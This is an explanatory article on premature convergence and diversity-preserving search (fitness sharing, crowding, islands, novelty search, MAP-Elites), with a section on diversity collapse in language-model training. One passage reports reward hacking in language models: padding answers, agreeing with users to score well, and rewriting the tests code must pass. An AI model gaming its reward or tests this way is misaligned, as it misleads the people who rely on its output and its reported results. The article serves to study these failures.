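# Quality-diversity and diversity-preserving search as remedies for premature convergence

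## Premature convergence and faulty objectives

Diversity-preserving search methods look for good solutions to a problem while deliberately keeping solutions of different kinds. The best-known recent ones, quality-diversity (QD) algorithms, look for the best solution of each of many kinds instead of a single best solution overall. Most of these methods come from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that borrows variation and selection from biology to solve design and optimisation problems. Researchers have since applied them to robotics, reinforcement learning and the training of language models.

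Quality-diversity and diversity-preserving search mainly address premature convergence, in which a population of candidate solutions loses variety before the search has found a good one. A different problem arises when the score that guides the search is faulty, so that the highest-scoring solution is not what anyone wanted. Both problems end in a disappointing result, so they can look alike despite having different causes.

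### The evolutionary loop

*An Overview of Genetic Algorithms* (Beasley, Bull and Martin, 1993) describes the standard genetic algorithm. The user first writes each candidate solution as a string of values, or genes. For a bridge, the genes might be the dimensions of the beams. The string is the genotype (or genome), and the finished bridge is the phenotype. The user also supplies a fitness function, which gives each candidate one number, such as the bridge's ratio of strength to weight. This number is the objective, the quantity the search is meant to increase.

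1. Population: generate a set of random genomes.
2. Scoring: compute the objective for each of them.
3. Selection: draw parents at random, with odds that favour the high scorers. A good candidate may become a parent several times in one generation, and a poor one not at all.
4. Recombination: cut two parents at the same random point and swap the tails. The parents 1010001110 and 0011010010, cut in the middle, give 1010010010 and 0011001110.
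5. Mutation: alter each gene of the offspring at random with a small probability.
6. Replacement: let the offspring form the new generation, and return to scoring.

Only selection uses the score. Recombination rearranges values already in the population, so once every member has the same value for some gene, only mutation can bring back the alternatives.

Over the generations, the population becomes more uniform and its average score rises towards its best. Beasley and colleagues use the definition from Kenneth De Jong's 1975 thesis, in which a gene has converged when 95% of the population share the same value for it, and the population has converged when all its genes have. Convergence is harmless if the search has found an excellent bridge, but it is premature if the population has filled with copies of a mediocre bridge and lost the gene values needed for a better one.

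### How one early leader fills the population

Selection alone can make a population converge within a few generations. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb calculated how quickly this happens by ignoring mutation and recombination and tracking the copies of a single best individual. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws two individuals at random and keeps the better one. An inferior individual is kept only if both draws are inferior, so if a share Q of the population is inferior in one generation, the share in the next is Q². In a population of 256 with one best individual, Q starts at 255/256. Copies of that individual make up about 12% of the population after five generations, 63% after eight and 98% after ten.

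The takeover time is the number of generations until all but one member of the population are copies of the leader. For tournaments of size s in a population of n, it is approximately (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s. With n = 256, that gives about 10.5 generations for tournaments of two and fewer than three for tournaments of sixteen. The size of the lead doesn't matter, because a bridge that is slightly better wins its tournaments as surely as one that is twice as good. If selection is instead proportional to score, and the scores lie evenly between zero and one, Goldberg and Deb's approximation gives a takeover time of roughly 1,400 generations for the same population.

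Real runs also have mutation and recombination, which keep producing new candidates, so these figures don't predict when a run will stall. Goldberg and Deb treat them as a guide to how long a search can run before mutation becomes its main source of novelty. They also describe how good gene values are lost during a run. A gene value with a small effect on the score can spread or die out because of the other values it appears with. If the early leader carries a bad value for a minor gene, that value spreads along with the leader's good ones. Mutation can restore a single lost value in reasonable time, but when several have to return together, the expected wait grows exponentially with their number.

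One remedy is to slow selection down. In *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, Rudolph argues for selection rules that never lose the best individual but take a long time to fill the population with it, so that the search can generate and test more alternatives before takeover. He offers this as a heuristic and warns that "diversity" is only vaguely defined in such comparisons. Goldberg and Deb doubt that slowing selection is enough alone, since a pace slow enough to avoid nearly all mistakes is probably too slow to be practical. One alternative they list is niching, which preserves different solutions side by side. Diversity-preserving methods develop this idea.

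### Low peaks and misleading slopes

All possible designs can be pictured as points on a map, with the height of the ground at each point representing the score. A local optimum is a peak that is higher than everything near it but not the highest on the map. The simplest search, hill climbing, takes only uphill steps, so it climbs whichever peak it starts beneath and stays there. Beasley and colleagues note that restarting from random points works well enough when there are few peaks. A converged population is in much the same position as a single hill climber, because its members are all on one hill.

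A landscape can be worse than bumpy if its objective is deceptive, meaning that improvements lead the search away from the best solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around the fingers when one pulls. Pulling looks like progress, but the way to get free is to push the fingers together, which looks like the opposite of escape. That push is a stepping stone, a solution from which the search can reach a better one. Stepping stones may score low themselves, so a method that keeps only high-scoring solutions can discard them.

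Researchers disagree about how common deception is. Lehman and Stanley cite some who think its importance is overstated and one who concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging. Part of the disagreement is over the definition. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive whenever a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the goal in reasonable time, so deception can be identified only after an algorithm has failed. A narrower definition, in which the landscape's slopes lead away from the goal, is easier to test because an experimenter can build a landscape with that property.

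In an invented example of premature convergence, a club wants a machine that throws a ball as far as possible, and scores each design by the distance it throws. In the first generation, a catapult throws 12 metres. Machines with a sling manage only 3, because a sling works only when its length, its release and the counterweight suit one another. A well-tuned sling would throw 60. After a dozen generations of tournaments, every machine is a catapult, and mutation improves the catapults to 15 metres and no further. The score is sound, because the machine with the highest possible score is also the one the club wants. The search fails to find that machine because it discards the poorly tuned slings that could have led to it.

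The catapults also show why it matters where one measures diversity. They may differ in beam width, rope and timber, so that hardly any gene has converged by De Jong's criterion, yet all do the same thing. Lehman and Stanley point out that many genomes collapse to a single behaviour, and that methods which encourage exploration may still be deceived if genetic differences correspond poorly to differences in behaviour. Conversely, changing a single gene, such as the one that controls the release, can turn a useless catapult into a good one. A claim that a method preserves diversity therefore means little until one knows which kind of diversity was measured.

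### When the highest peak is the wrong one

People often can't measure their real goal directly, so they score solutions on a proxy, an objective that correlates with the goal but measures it imperfectly. An exploit is a solution that scores high on the proxy without serving the real goal.

Suppose that the club scores each machine by how long the ball stays in the air instead of how far it goes, on the theory that a ball which stays up longer goes further. For a ball launched at 20 metres a second over level ground, with no air resistance, the theory holds up to an angle of 45 degrees, where the ball flies for 2.9 seconds and lands 41 metres away. Beyond 45 degrees, the time keeps rising while the distance falls. The best score, 4.1 seconds, goes to a machine that throws the ball straight up, so that it lands where it started. Any competent hill climb will end on this exploit, because the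 score has no valleys to cross and no slopes that lead away from its maximum.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this precisely. Let J₁(π) be the value of a behaviour π under the true objective and J₂(π) its value under the proxy. The two objectives are hackable if the proxy ranks some pair of behaviours in the wrong order, that is, if there are behaviours π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). The stopwatch is such a proxy because a throw at 60 degrees stays in the air longer than one at 45 degrees (3.5 seconds against 2.9) but travels less far (35 metres against 41).

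An incomplete proxy need not be hackable, however. In an example from the same paper, a household robot should clean three equally important rooms and can either clean or skip each one. If the proxy counts two of the rooms, no gain on the proxy can lower the true value. If it counts only one, the attic, the robot scores better by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning those two is worth twice as much.

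The trouble may not show for a long time. Skalse and colleagues describe reinforcement-learning experiments in which the proxy and the true reward first rise together, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. The club's stopwatch times follow the same pattern as it raises the angle of its throws. Early success on a proxy is therefore weak evidence that further optimisation is safe.

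A better search can fix premature convergence, but it can make exploits worse. Any method that gets a club off the catapult hill helps if the club measures distance. But if it uses a stopwatch, the club is better off with a run that stalls at 40 degrees than with one that reaches the top. Skalse and colleagues treat convergence to suboptimal behaviour as a known issue in its own right, and observe that better optimisation often suddenly changes what a system does. They mention a simulated running robot that started cartwheeling and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

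Both failures can also occur in the same run. A search may converge early on an exploit that is only a local peak, while a legitimate solution elsewhere scores higher. Preserving variety could then fix both problems. If the exploit is the highest peak, a varied population might still contain a 45-degree machine, but selecting by stopwatch time would not pick it out.

### The same narrowing in language-model training

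Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, can lose diversity even though it has no population in the evolutionary sense. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way to train language models on mathematics and code, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the correct answers more probable. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting feedback loop. Every correct answer earns the same reward. A type of solution with a small early lead is sampled more often, receives more reinforcement, and is then sampled more often still. As another type becomes rare, its expected contribution to the next update shrinks towards zero, so the loss is hard to reverse. This closely resembles takeover in a genetic algorithm, except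 that a rare answer keeps some small probability, whereas a genome can disappear altogether.

To measure the effect, they built problems with several correct solutions and a checker that identifies which one the model has found. Their main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. For a three-billion-parameter model, training lowered this probability in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training objectives and five kinds of task, while accuracy in the study held or improved. The starkest case was Python programming, where the model could solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

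A user who will accept any correct answer may not mind a loss of diversity, but the loss matters when the model gets many attempts at a hard problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes over its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its single-attempt success rate on two harder benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, links the stall in accuracy to the loss of diversity. It reports that early gains go with a fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different outputs, and that accuracy stops improving once entropy has collapsed.

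Chen and colleagues also found that, early in training, the model learned to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, even as it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems for which none of eight sampled answers had yet succeeded, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts on difficult benchmarks than the untrained model did. An overall decline can therefore hide new successes, and the choice of what to reinforce matters as well as the amount.

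The narrowing in these experiments occurs among correct answers, so the results are relevant to premature convergence but hardly at all to exploits. Exploits are fairly common elsewhere in language-model training. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey cases that include padding answers because a reward model scores longer answers higher, agreeing with the user because agreement scores well, and rewriting the tests that a program was supposed to pass. They trace such cases to evaluators that give the same score to very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Variety alone does not protect against this problem, because a varied set of answers may contain several kinds of exploit.

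### The two questions

Evidence about diversity-preserving methods has to answer two questions, and an answer to one does not carry over to the other.

1. Does keeping different kinds of solution alive prevent premature convergence, so that the search reaches a better value of its objective than it would by spending the same effort on the highest scorers alone?
2. When the objective is a proxy, does keeping different kinds of solution alive make the search less likely to end on an exploit, as judged by an independent check, meaning a measure of the real goal that the search did not optimise?

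## Fitness sharing, islands and novelty search

Niching, which Goldberg and Deb list as an alternative to slower selection, changes which candidates compete. In a simple genetic algorithm, every machine in the throwing club's population competes with every other, so the catapults replace the slings. A niching method makes similar candidates compete mainly among themselves, which lets a population occupy several peaks at once. The survey *Seeking multiple solutions* also calls these methods "multi-solution", to distinguish finding many peaks from finding the single best peak on a landscape that has many. Someone worried about premature convergence usually wants the single best peak, and keeps candidates on other peaks only in case one of those turns out to be higher.

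### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing treats each peak as a habitat with a fixed supply of food, which the individuals living there have to divide. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, trace the idea to John Holland and credit Goldberg and Richardson, who published in 1987, with improving it. The algorithm replaces each individual's objective value fᵢ with a shared value:

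shared fitness of i = fᵢ / mᵢ, where mᵢ = Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ)

sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d < σ, and 0 otherwise

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between individuals i and j, and σ is the niche radius, beyond which two individuals no longer count as similar. The constant α sets the shape of the curve. With the usual value of 1, sh falls linearly from 1 for identical individuals to 0 at the radius. The niche count mᵢ sums sh over the whole population, including i itself, so it is never less than 1. Suppose σ is 10 and an individual has one exact copy, one neighbour at distance 4 and another at distance 12. Its niche count is 1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0 = 2.6, and the algorithm divides its objective value by 2.6.

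Suppose 12 individuals sit on top of two peaks, of heights 10 and 5, that lie further apart than σ. If 11 of them are on the taller peak, each has a shared fitness of 10/11, or about 0.91, while the one on the lower peak has 5. That individual is more than five times as likely to become a parent as any of the others, although its raw score is half of theirs. Its advantage disappears once the population has split 8 to 4, because 10/8 and 5/4 are both 1.25.

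Under fitness sharing, the shared fitnesses of the individuals on a peak add up to the peak's height, however many individuals there are. Selection in proportion to shared fitness therefore gives the two peaks offspring in the ratio 10 to 5 on average, as long as both are occupied. If a peak loses all its occupants, sharing cannot repopulate it until mutation or recombination finds it again.

Fitness sharing keeps more of the population on the taller peak even if that peak is an exploit. If the peak of height 10 comes from a fault in the score and the peak of height 5 is a sound design, sharing settles on eight exploits and four sound designs. This is better than twelve exploits because the sound design survives the run. But the calculation does not distinguish sound designs from exploits, and a user who picks the highest raw score will get an exploit.

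Sareni and Krähenbühl consider the choice of σ the method's main flaw. A good value depends on how far apart the peaks are, which the user rarely knows in advance, and using a single radius assumes that they are about equally spaced. If σ is wide enough to cover both peaks in the example, the crowd on the taller peak also reduces the shared fitness of individuals on the lower one, so sharing protects them much less. A very small σ penalises almost nothing except near-copies.

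Users can also raise the objective to a power before dividing it, which makes the peaks stand out more clearly. With a power of 2, peak heights of 10 and 5 become 100 and 25, and the split of 12 individuals between the two peaks changes from 8 and 4 to an average of 9.6 and 2.4. If the power is too high, a few of the fittest individuals dominate and the population converges prematurely again, so Sareni and Krähenbühl recommend changing the power gradually during the run.

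How the algorithm selects and recombines parents also matters. Recombining parents from different peaks often produces poor offspring, so some versions restrict which individuals may mate. In tests on functions with five peaks, Sareni and Krähenbühl found that tournament selection could not maintain stable groups. A form of proportional selection designed to reduce sampling error worked best.

Clearing, a stricter variant of fitness sharing, gives all of a niche's resources to its best one or few individuals and sets the fitness of the others to zero.

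### Crowding and speciation

Crowding methods protect diversity when a new individual enters the population. In De Jong's original version, each offspring replaces the most similar member of a small random sample. The sample may contain nothing very similar, so a new catapult can displace a sling, and such errors limited the method's success on landscapes with many peaks. Sareni and Krähenbühl credit the improved version, deterministic crowding, to Samir Mahfoud, who wrote his doctoral thesis, *Niching methods for genetic algorithms* (1995), on this family of techniques. It works as follows:

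1. Take two parents and produce two children by recombination and mutation.
2. Match each child with one parent, using whichever of the two possible pairings puts the more similar individuals together.
3. Within each pair, let the child replace the parent if it scores higher. Otherwise keep the parent.

Suppose the parents are at positions 2 and 9 on a line, and the children are at 3 and 8. Matching 2 with 3 and 9 with 8 gives a total distance of 2, while the other pairing gives 12, so the algorithm uses the first. The child at 3 has to beat only the parent at 2, and neither competes with the parent at 9, however good it is. The method needs a measure of distance but no radius. The share of the population on each peak depends more on where the individuals started than on the peak's height.

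Speciation divides the population into explicit groups. *A species conserving genetic algorithm for multimodal function optimization* (2002) describes a simple form, in which each species is built around a dominant individual, the species seed. The algorithm copies the seeds into the next generation, so a species does not die out merely because its best member was not selected.

NEAT, the method for evolving neural networks that Lehman and Stanley used in their experiments, forms species for a different reason: to protect new designs. It starts with small networks and adds parts over the generations, labelling each new part so that it can recognise shared ancestry. It groups networks with many labels in common into the same species and reduces competition between species. This gives a network with a new part time to adjust before it must compete with older, better-tuned designs, which is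 the protection the club's poorly tuned slings need.

NEAT protects new structures and uses a form of fitness sharing, but Lehman and Stanley report that misleading objectives still deceived it.

### Islands

Island models keep groups apart without measuring similarity at all:

1. Divide the population into several subpopulations, the islands.
2. Run an ordinary evolutionary algorithm on each island for a fixed number of generations, or until progress there stops.
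3. Copy a few individuals, often the best, to neighbouring islands, where they replace the worst members or random ones.
4. Return to the second step.

Splitting a population into islands can slow takeover considerably. In a single population of 256, takeover under tournaments of two takes about 10.5 generations. Suppose instead that the club splits the 256 machines into eight islands of 32, arranges them in a one-way ring and sends the best machine to the next island every 20 generations. The leader fills its own island in about seven generations, but its copies need seven migrations to reach the last island, which they fill at about generation 147. Until then, the more distant islands can keep improving their slings.

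Migrating more often or adding routes between islands shortens this delay. The cellular model is a finer-grained version that places each individual on a grid and lets it mate only with its neighbours, so a successful design spreads gradually from where it arose.

Individuals compete only within their own island, so separation gives different solutions time to develop but doesn't require the islands to find different ones. If most random starting populations lead to catapults, eight islands may well all produce catapults.

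### Novelty search

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008, keeps the evolutionary loop but selects parents for unusual behaviour instead of a high objective value. The user has to supply a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of its final position. For a simulated two-legged walker, they recorded the position of its centre of mass once a second for 15 seconds, because two ways of walking can end in the same place.

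Each generation then runs as follows:

1. Test every candidate and record its descriptor.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours among the behaviours of the current population and those in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Average the distances to those neighbours. This average is the novelty score.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold, ρ_min.
5. Check whether any candidate has reached the goal, and stop if one has.
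6. Otherwise, choose parents by novelty score, produce offspring and begin again.

The objective appears only in the fifth step, and it has no influence on which candidates reproduce. In symbols, the novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 in both experiments.

In an example small enough to calculate by hand, k is 3 and the club describes each throw by the ball's distance and maximum height, both in metres. The search has already seen four throws. The new machine is either a sling whose ball travels 3 metres and reaches a height of 1, or a catapult whose ball travels 12 metres and reaches a height of 6.

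| Throw already seen (distance, height) | Distance from the sling at (3, 1) | Distance from the catapult at (12, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) | 5 | 6.1 |
| (12, 1) | 9 | 5 |
| (15, 6) | 13 | 3 |
| (15, 10) | 15 | 5 |

The sling's novelty score is (5 + 9 + 13)/3 = 9, and the catapult's is (3 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 4.3. The sling is therefore the better candidate for a parent, although it throws only a quarter as far. With a threshold of 6, the sling enters the archive and the catapult doesn't. If another sling then makes exactly the same throw, its nearest neighbour is at distance 0, so it scores only (0 + 5 + 9)/3, or about 4.7.

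The threshold usually changes during a run. In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen describe the standard rule, which raises the threshold by a fixed percentage when too many candidates have recently entered the archive and lowers it when none have. In their simulated maze tests, a simpler archive of individuals picked at random from each generation worked better. A k of 15 worked reasonably well with every type of archive they tried.

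Researchers disagree about what the archive does. Lehman and Stanley argue that it records where the search has been and so discourages backtracking. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, argue that a large archive can make the search go back, and that going back is often useful. They built a toy problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral, with mutations and a distance measure that both favour its outer turns. Without an archive, the population stayed near the outer edge. With an unlimited archive, recorded behaviours gradually filled the outer turns, making them less novel, and the population moved back towards the centre, eventually covering the whole spiral.

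Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small for this, and consistent success required more than 1,000. By contrast, Lehman and Stanley lost no performance in a maze when they capped the archive at 250. A spiral has only one route between any two points, so it probably exaggerates the need to backtrack.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search can reach a goal without selecting for it because a task allows only so many simple behaviours, however many genomes there are. A two-legged robot can fall over in various ways, but once the search has tried them, the easiest way to do something new is to stay upright for a moment. Walking then emerges as another new behaviour. In their deceptive maze, novelty search reached the goal far more reliably than the same algorithm did when it selected for the objective.

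The argument requires that the range of behaviours is limited and that the descriptor records the right differences. If the club's descriptor included the direction in which the ball rolled after landing, the search could collect new directions indefinitely without learning to throw. A descriptor can also record too little. If it held only the ball's distance from a target flag, a ball that fell 10 metres short would look the same as one that flew 10 metres too far, although the two machines might lead to quite different designs. Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviours does harm when it hides stepping stones and may help when it removes differences irrelevant to the task.

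### Minimal criteria and mixtures with the objective

Minimal-criteria novelty search narrows the range of behaviours by adding a test that every candidate must pass to reproduce. Among those that pass, the algorithm selects by novelty as before. Lehman and Stanley take the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but must all reproduce. The club might require the ball to travel at least 2 metres. That would exclude machines that drop the ball right beside them, even if they do so in a new way, while the poorly tuned slings would pass.

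The user has to choose a sensible threshold. If no machine in the first generation meets it, there are no candidates to select by novelty, and if it is set at 10 metres, the slings disappear just as they would under ordinary selection. A progressive version sets the threshold automatically. In the form Gomes and colleagues tested, candidates below the median objective value of their generation score zero, and the others keep their novelty scores.

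With an automatic bar, selection on the objective can again discard stepping stones. In a population of mostly 12-metre catapults, a 3-metre sling falls below the median however novel it is. Consistent with this, Gomes and colleagues found that the progressive version did better than pure novelty search in their less deceptive mazes and worse in the highly deceptive ones.

Other mixtures add the novelty and objective scores or treat them as separate goals to pursue at once. Pure novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has been found, so Lehman and Stanley suggest tuning its most promising results with an ordinary objective-based search. MAP-Elites uses the objective to choose between solutions of the same kind.

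### How each method handles a faulty score

These methods differ more when the club scores machines by stopwatch than they would under a sound score. Fitness sharing reduces the stopwatch scores of machines that crowd together. If the only possible throws were at 45 degrees (2.9 seconds) and straight up (4.1 seconds), and σ was smaller than the gap between them, 12 machines would balance at about seven vertical throwers and five at 45 degrees. Deterministic crowding doesn't protect the good 45-degree throwers in this way. A child that throws slightly more steeply than its parent scores higher and replaces it, so each line of descent can reach vertical throws in small steps.

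Islands prevent the first vertical thrower from immediately taking over the whole population. But every island uses the same stopwatch, and there is no fitness valley between 45 degrees and the vertical, so each island can reach the exploit by itself, and migration only speeds this up.

Novelty search ignores the stopwatch time when it chooses parents. If the descriptor includes the landing point, a throw that lands 41 metres away can count as just as novel as one that comes straight down. Novelty search doesn't guard against simulator faults, though, because a bug that sends the ball through the floor produces a behaviour unlike any in the archive, which counts as novel.

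The machine the club ends up with depends on the stopping test. If the club stops at the first throw that stays up for 4 seconds, it gets a machine that throws at nearly 80 degrees or more. If it stops at the first throw that lands 40 metres away, it gets one that throws at close to 45 degrees.

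## MAP-Elites and other algorithms that keep the best of each kind

Novelty search can discover a sling, but it doesn't select for slings that throw further. Quality-diversity algorithms bring back the objective and use it mainly to compare similar solutions, so a sling competes mostly with other slings rather than with catapults.

### Novelty search with local competition

The first of these algorithms was novelty search with local competition (NSLC). Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, used it to evolve simulated creatures that travel as far as they can. Earlier systems tended to fill the whole population with one body plan. Lehman and Stanley wanted a single run to produce many body plans, each moving well for its kind. A tall, light creature may never outrun a squat one, and if the two compete directly, the tall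 one disappears before evolution has found its best way of moving.

NSLC describes each creature by its height, mass and number of active joints, and calculates its novelty score from its 15 nearest neighbours in that space. The creature's local competition score is the number of those neighbours it outperforms. A tall creature that travels 2 metres and beats 12 of its neighbours therefore scores higher on local competition than a squat one that travels 20 metres but beats only 5 of its own.

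The algorithm treats the two scores as separate goals. One creature dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, and selection favours creatures that no other dominates. Lehman and Stanley added a third goal that protects genomes of unusual size.

They compared four versions over 15 runs each. Local competition made the best use of the different body plans, and a typical run ended with a one-legged hopper, a crab-like creature and two kinds of quadruped in the same population. But the creatures that travelled furthest came from a version that combined novelty with competition across the whole population. Local competition did about as well on distance as selecting for distance without novelty. The experiment shows that NSLC preserves variety, but not that it produces creatures that travel further.

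### The MAP-Elites loop

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaced the shifting neighbourhoods of NSLC with fixed cells. The user chooses a few descriptor dimensions and divides each into intervals to form a grid. Each cell holds at most one solution, its elite, and the grid of elites is the archive. MAP-Elites selects parents directly from the archive because it has no separate population.

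1. Start: generate some random candidates, test them and place each in its cell, keeping the best if several fall in the same one.
2. Draw a parent: pick one of the filled cells at random, all with equal probability, and take its elite.
3. Mutate: make a randomly altered copy of the parent. Some versions also recombine two parents.
4. Score: test the copy and record its objective value.
5. Describe: compute its descriptor from the same test, and look up the cell to which that descriptor belongs.
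6. Store: if the cell is empty, put the copy in it. If the copy scores higher than the cell's elite, replace the elite. Otherwise discard the copy.
7. Return to the second step until the budget runs out.

The second step gives a poor elite in one cell the same chance to reproduce as an excellent elite in another, so a high scorer can't take over the archive by having more offspring. The fifth step has to follow the test because nobody knows in advance which genomes lead to which cells. The algorithm can only mutate the machines it has and test which cells the results belong in, so it can't directly generate a light machine that throws at 50 degrees.

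The sixth step of MAP-Elites needs only one comparison, whereas NSLC must search for neighbours. NSLC also ranks its local scores across the whole population, so the areas it searches most change during a run. Mouret and Clune consider MAP-Elites easier to predict for this reason.

### Five candidates on a small grid

Suppose the throwing club scores its machines by distance and describes them by launch angle and mass. It divides the angle into three ranges (below 30 degrees, 30 to 60, and above 60) and the mass into three (below 50 kilograms, 50 to 100, and above 100), which gives nine cells, all empty at the start.

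| Candidate | Angle | Mass | Distance | Outcome | Cells filled | Sum of elites' distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random catapult | 40° | 80 kg | 12 m | Empty cell: store | 1 | 12 |
| Random sling | 70° | 30 kg | 3 m | Empty cell: store | 2 | 15 |
| Mutant of the catapult | 42° | 85 kg | 14 m | Beats 12 m: replace | 2 | 17 |
| Mutant of the sling | 65° | 35 kg | 2 m | Worse than 3 m: discard | 2 | 17 |
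| Mutant of the sling | 50° | 40 kg | 9 m | Empty cell: store | 3 | 26 |

The 3-metre sling would have lost any tournament against a catapult. Here it survives and produces a sling that throws 9 metres. If a later mutant of that sling weighs 60 kilograms and throws 20 metres, it will land in the catapult's cell and replace the catapult. When a solution found while improving one cell turns out to improve another, Mouret and Clune call it goal switching. They traced the ancestry of elites in one of their experiments and found that most parents came from nearby cells, but whole lines of descent moved long distances across the grid.

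### Coverage and QD score

Coverage is the share of cells that the search has filled, here 3 out of 9, or 33%. Mouret and Clune count only cells that some solution can fill, because physical laws may rule out others. The QD score adds up the objective values of all the elites:

QD score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

where Qᵢ is the best value found in cell i, or 0 if the cell is empty, and t is the number of cells. Pugh and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, use it as their main measure. The club's archive has a QD score of 14 + 3 + 9 = 26.

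Neither number directly measures premature convergence. An archive with a single 26-metre machine would have the same QD score as the club's three mediocre machines combined, and coverage doesn't depend on quality. Pugh and colleagues ran MAP-Elites 20 times in a simulated maze, using a grid of 1,024 cells. Most runs reached a QD score between 950,000 and 1,000,000, close to the maximum of 1,024,000. Three runs reached only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, although they too had filled every cell. Many of their cells held robots that drove around inside the maze's main dead end. One also has to look at a search's best single solution to find out whether it has reached a better peak.

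Mouret and Clune reported mixed results for MAP-Elites. In a pattern-recognition task for small neural networks, it found better single solutions than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition (NSLC) or random sampling, given the same number of evaluations. In a soft-robot design task, it filled far more of the grid than two other evolutionary algorithms, but its best robot was not significantly faster than theirs. They called all these data preliminary, and some of the robot runs had not finished.

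### Better cells and better mutations

Qin, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization*, counted 716 publications on the subject from 2015 to 2024. They group improvements to the algorithms by which part of the search loop each one changes: the container that stores solutions, the selection of parents or the mutation.

A grid becomes impractical when the descriptor has many dimensions. With ten intervals per dimension, a grid has 100 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. CVT-MAP-Elites (2018) lets the user fix the number of cells instead. It spreads that many points evenly through the descriptor space and assigns each descriptor to the cell of its nearest point, a division called a Voronoi tessellation.

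The archive then stays small, but its cells become large, as Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) point out in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*. With 10,000 equal cells, each cell spans about 1% of the range of each dimension in a two-dimensional space, but about 40% in a ten-dimensional one. A small mutation rarely moves a solution out of such a large cell, so the search has trouble reaching new cells.

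Other versions replace random mutation because plain MAP-Elites needs a great many tests. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) reports that elites with very different behaviour often have similar genomes. If good solutions share genetic features, moving a parent towards or away from another elite is more likely to preserve those features than mutating it in a random direction.

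CMA-ME (2020) learns useful directions for mutation during the search. It builds on CMA-ES, an optimiser that draws mutants from a bell-shaped cloud around a central point and reshapes the cloud after each batch. In CMA-ME, a mutant counts as a success if it fills an empty cell or beats the elite in its cell, so the cloud stretches towards changes that have recently improved the archive.

Gradients can guide the search when they are available. Differentiable QD (2021) covers problems where one can calculate how a small change to a solution will alter both its score and its descriptor. The search can then move towards a higher score, a different cell, or a mix of the two. PGA-MAP-Elites (2021) is for robot controllers, where the simulator usually provides no such gradient. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward from recorded experience. The critic's gradient is used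 to improve some of the offspring, and ordinary variation produces the rest.

Predicting scores can also reduce the testing needed. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) pairs MAP-Elites with a surrogate, a model that takes little compute and is trained on designs already tested. The search explores using the surrogate's estimates and runs the full tests only on selected designs. Because the surrogate approximates the real scores, the archive may fill with designs whose scores it overestimates unless the tests reveal the errors.

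### Learned descriptors and archives without cells

A user who can't say which differences matter can let the search learn a descriptor. AURORA, an algorithm from 2019, trains a network to compress a record of each candidate's behaviour into a few numbers, which serve as the descriptor. The user doesn't have to write one, but gives up control over which differences count. *Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (2023) uses neither a descriptor nor an archive. Its method evolves several species of robot controller separately and encourages them to visit different situations.

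Learned descriptors don't fit a fixed grid, because their range is unknown and changes as the network learns. An archive can instead impose a minimum distance between its members, but then the user has to choose the distance. Dominated Novelty Search avoids both choices. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, give each solution a score for survival based only on solutions that are fitter than it:

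survival score of i = average distance in descriptor space from i to its k nearest fitter solutions, or infinity if none is fitter

The algorithm keeps the solutions with the highest survival scores. Suppose k is 2, the descriptor is launch angle and the club has room for three of these four machines:

| Angle | Distance thrown | Distances to fitter machines | Survival score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 14 m | none | infinite |
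| 47° | 12 m | 2 | 2 |
| 50° | 9 m | 3, 5 | 4 |
| 70° | 3 m | 20, 23, 25 | 21.5 |

The club discards the 12-metre machine, its second-best thrower, because a better machine does nearly the same thing. It keeps the 3-metre machine because no better machine resembles it. In general, a solution survives by scoring well or by differing from those that score better.

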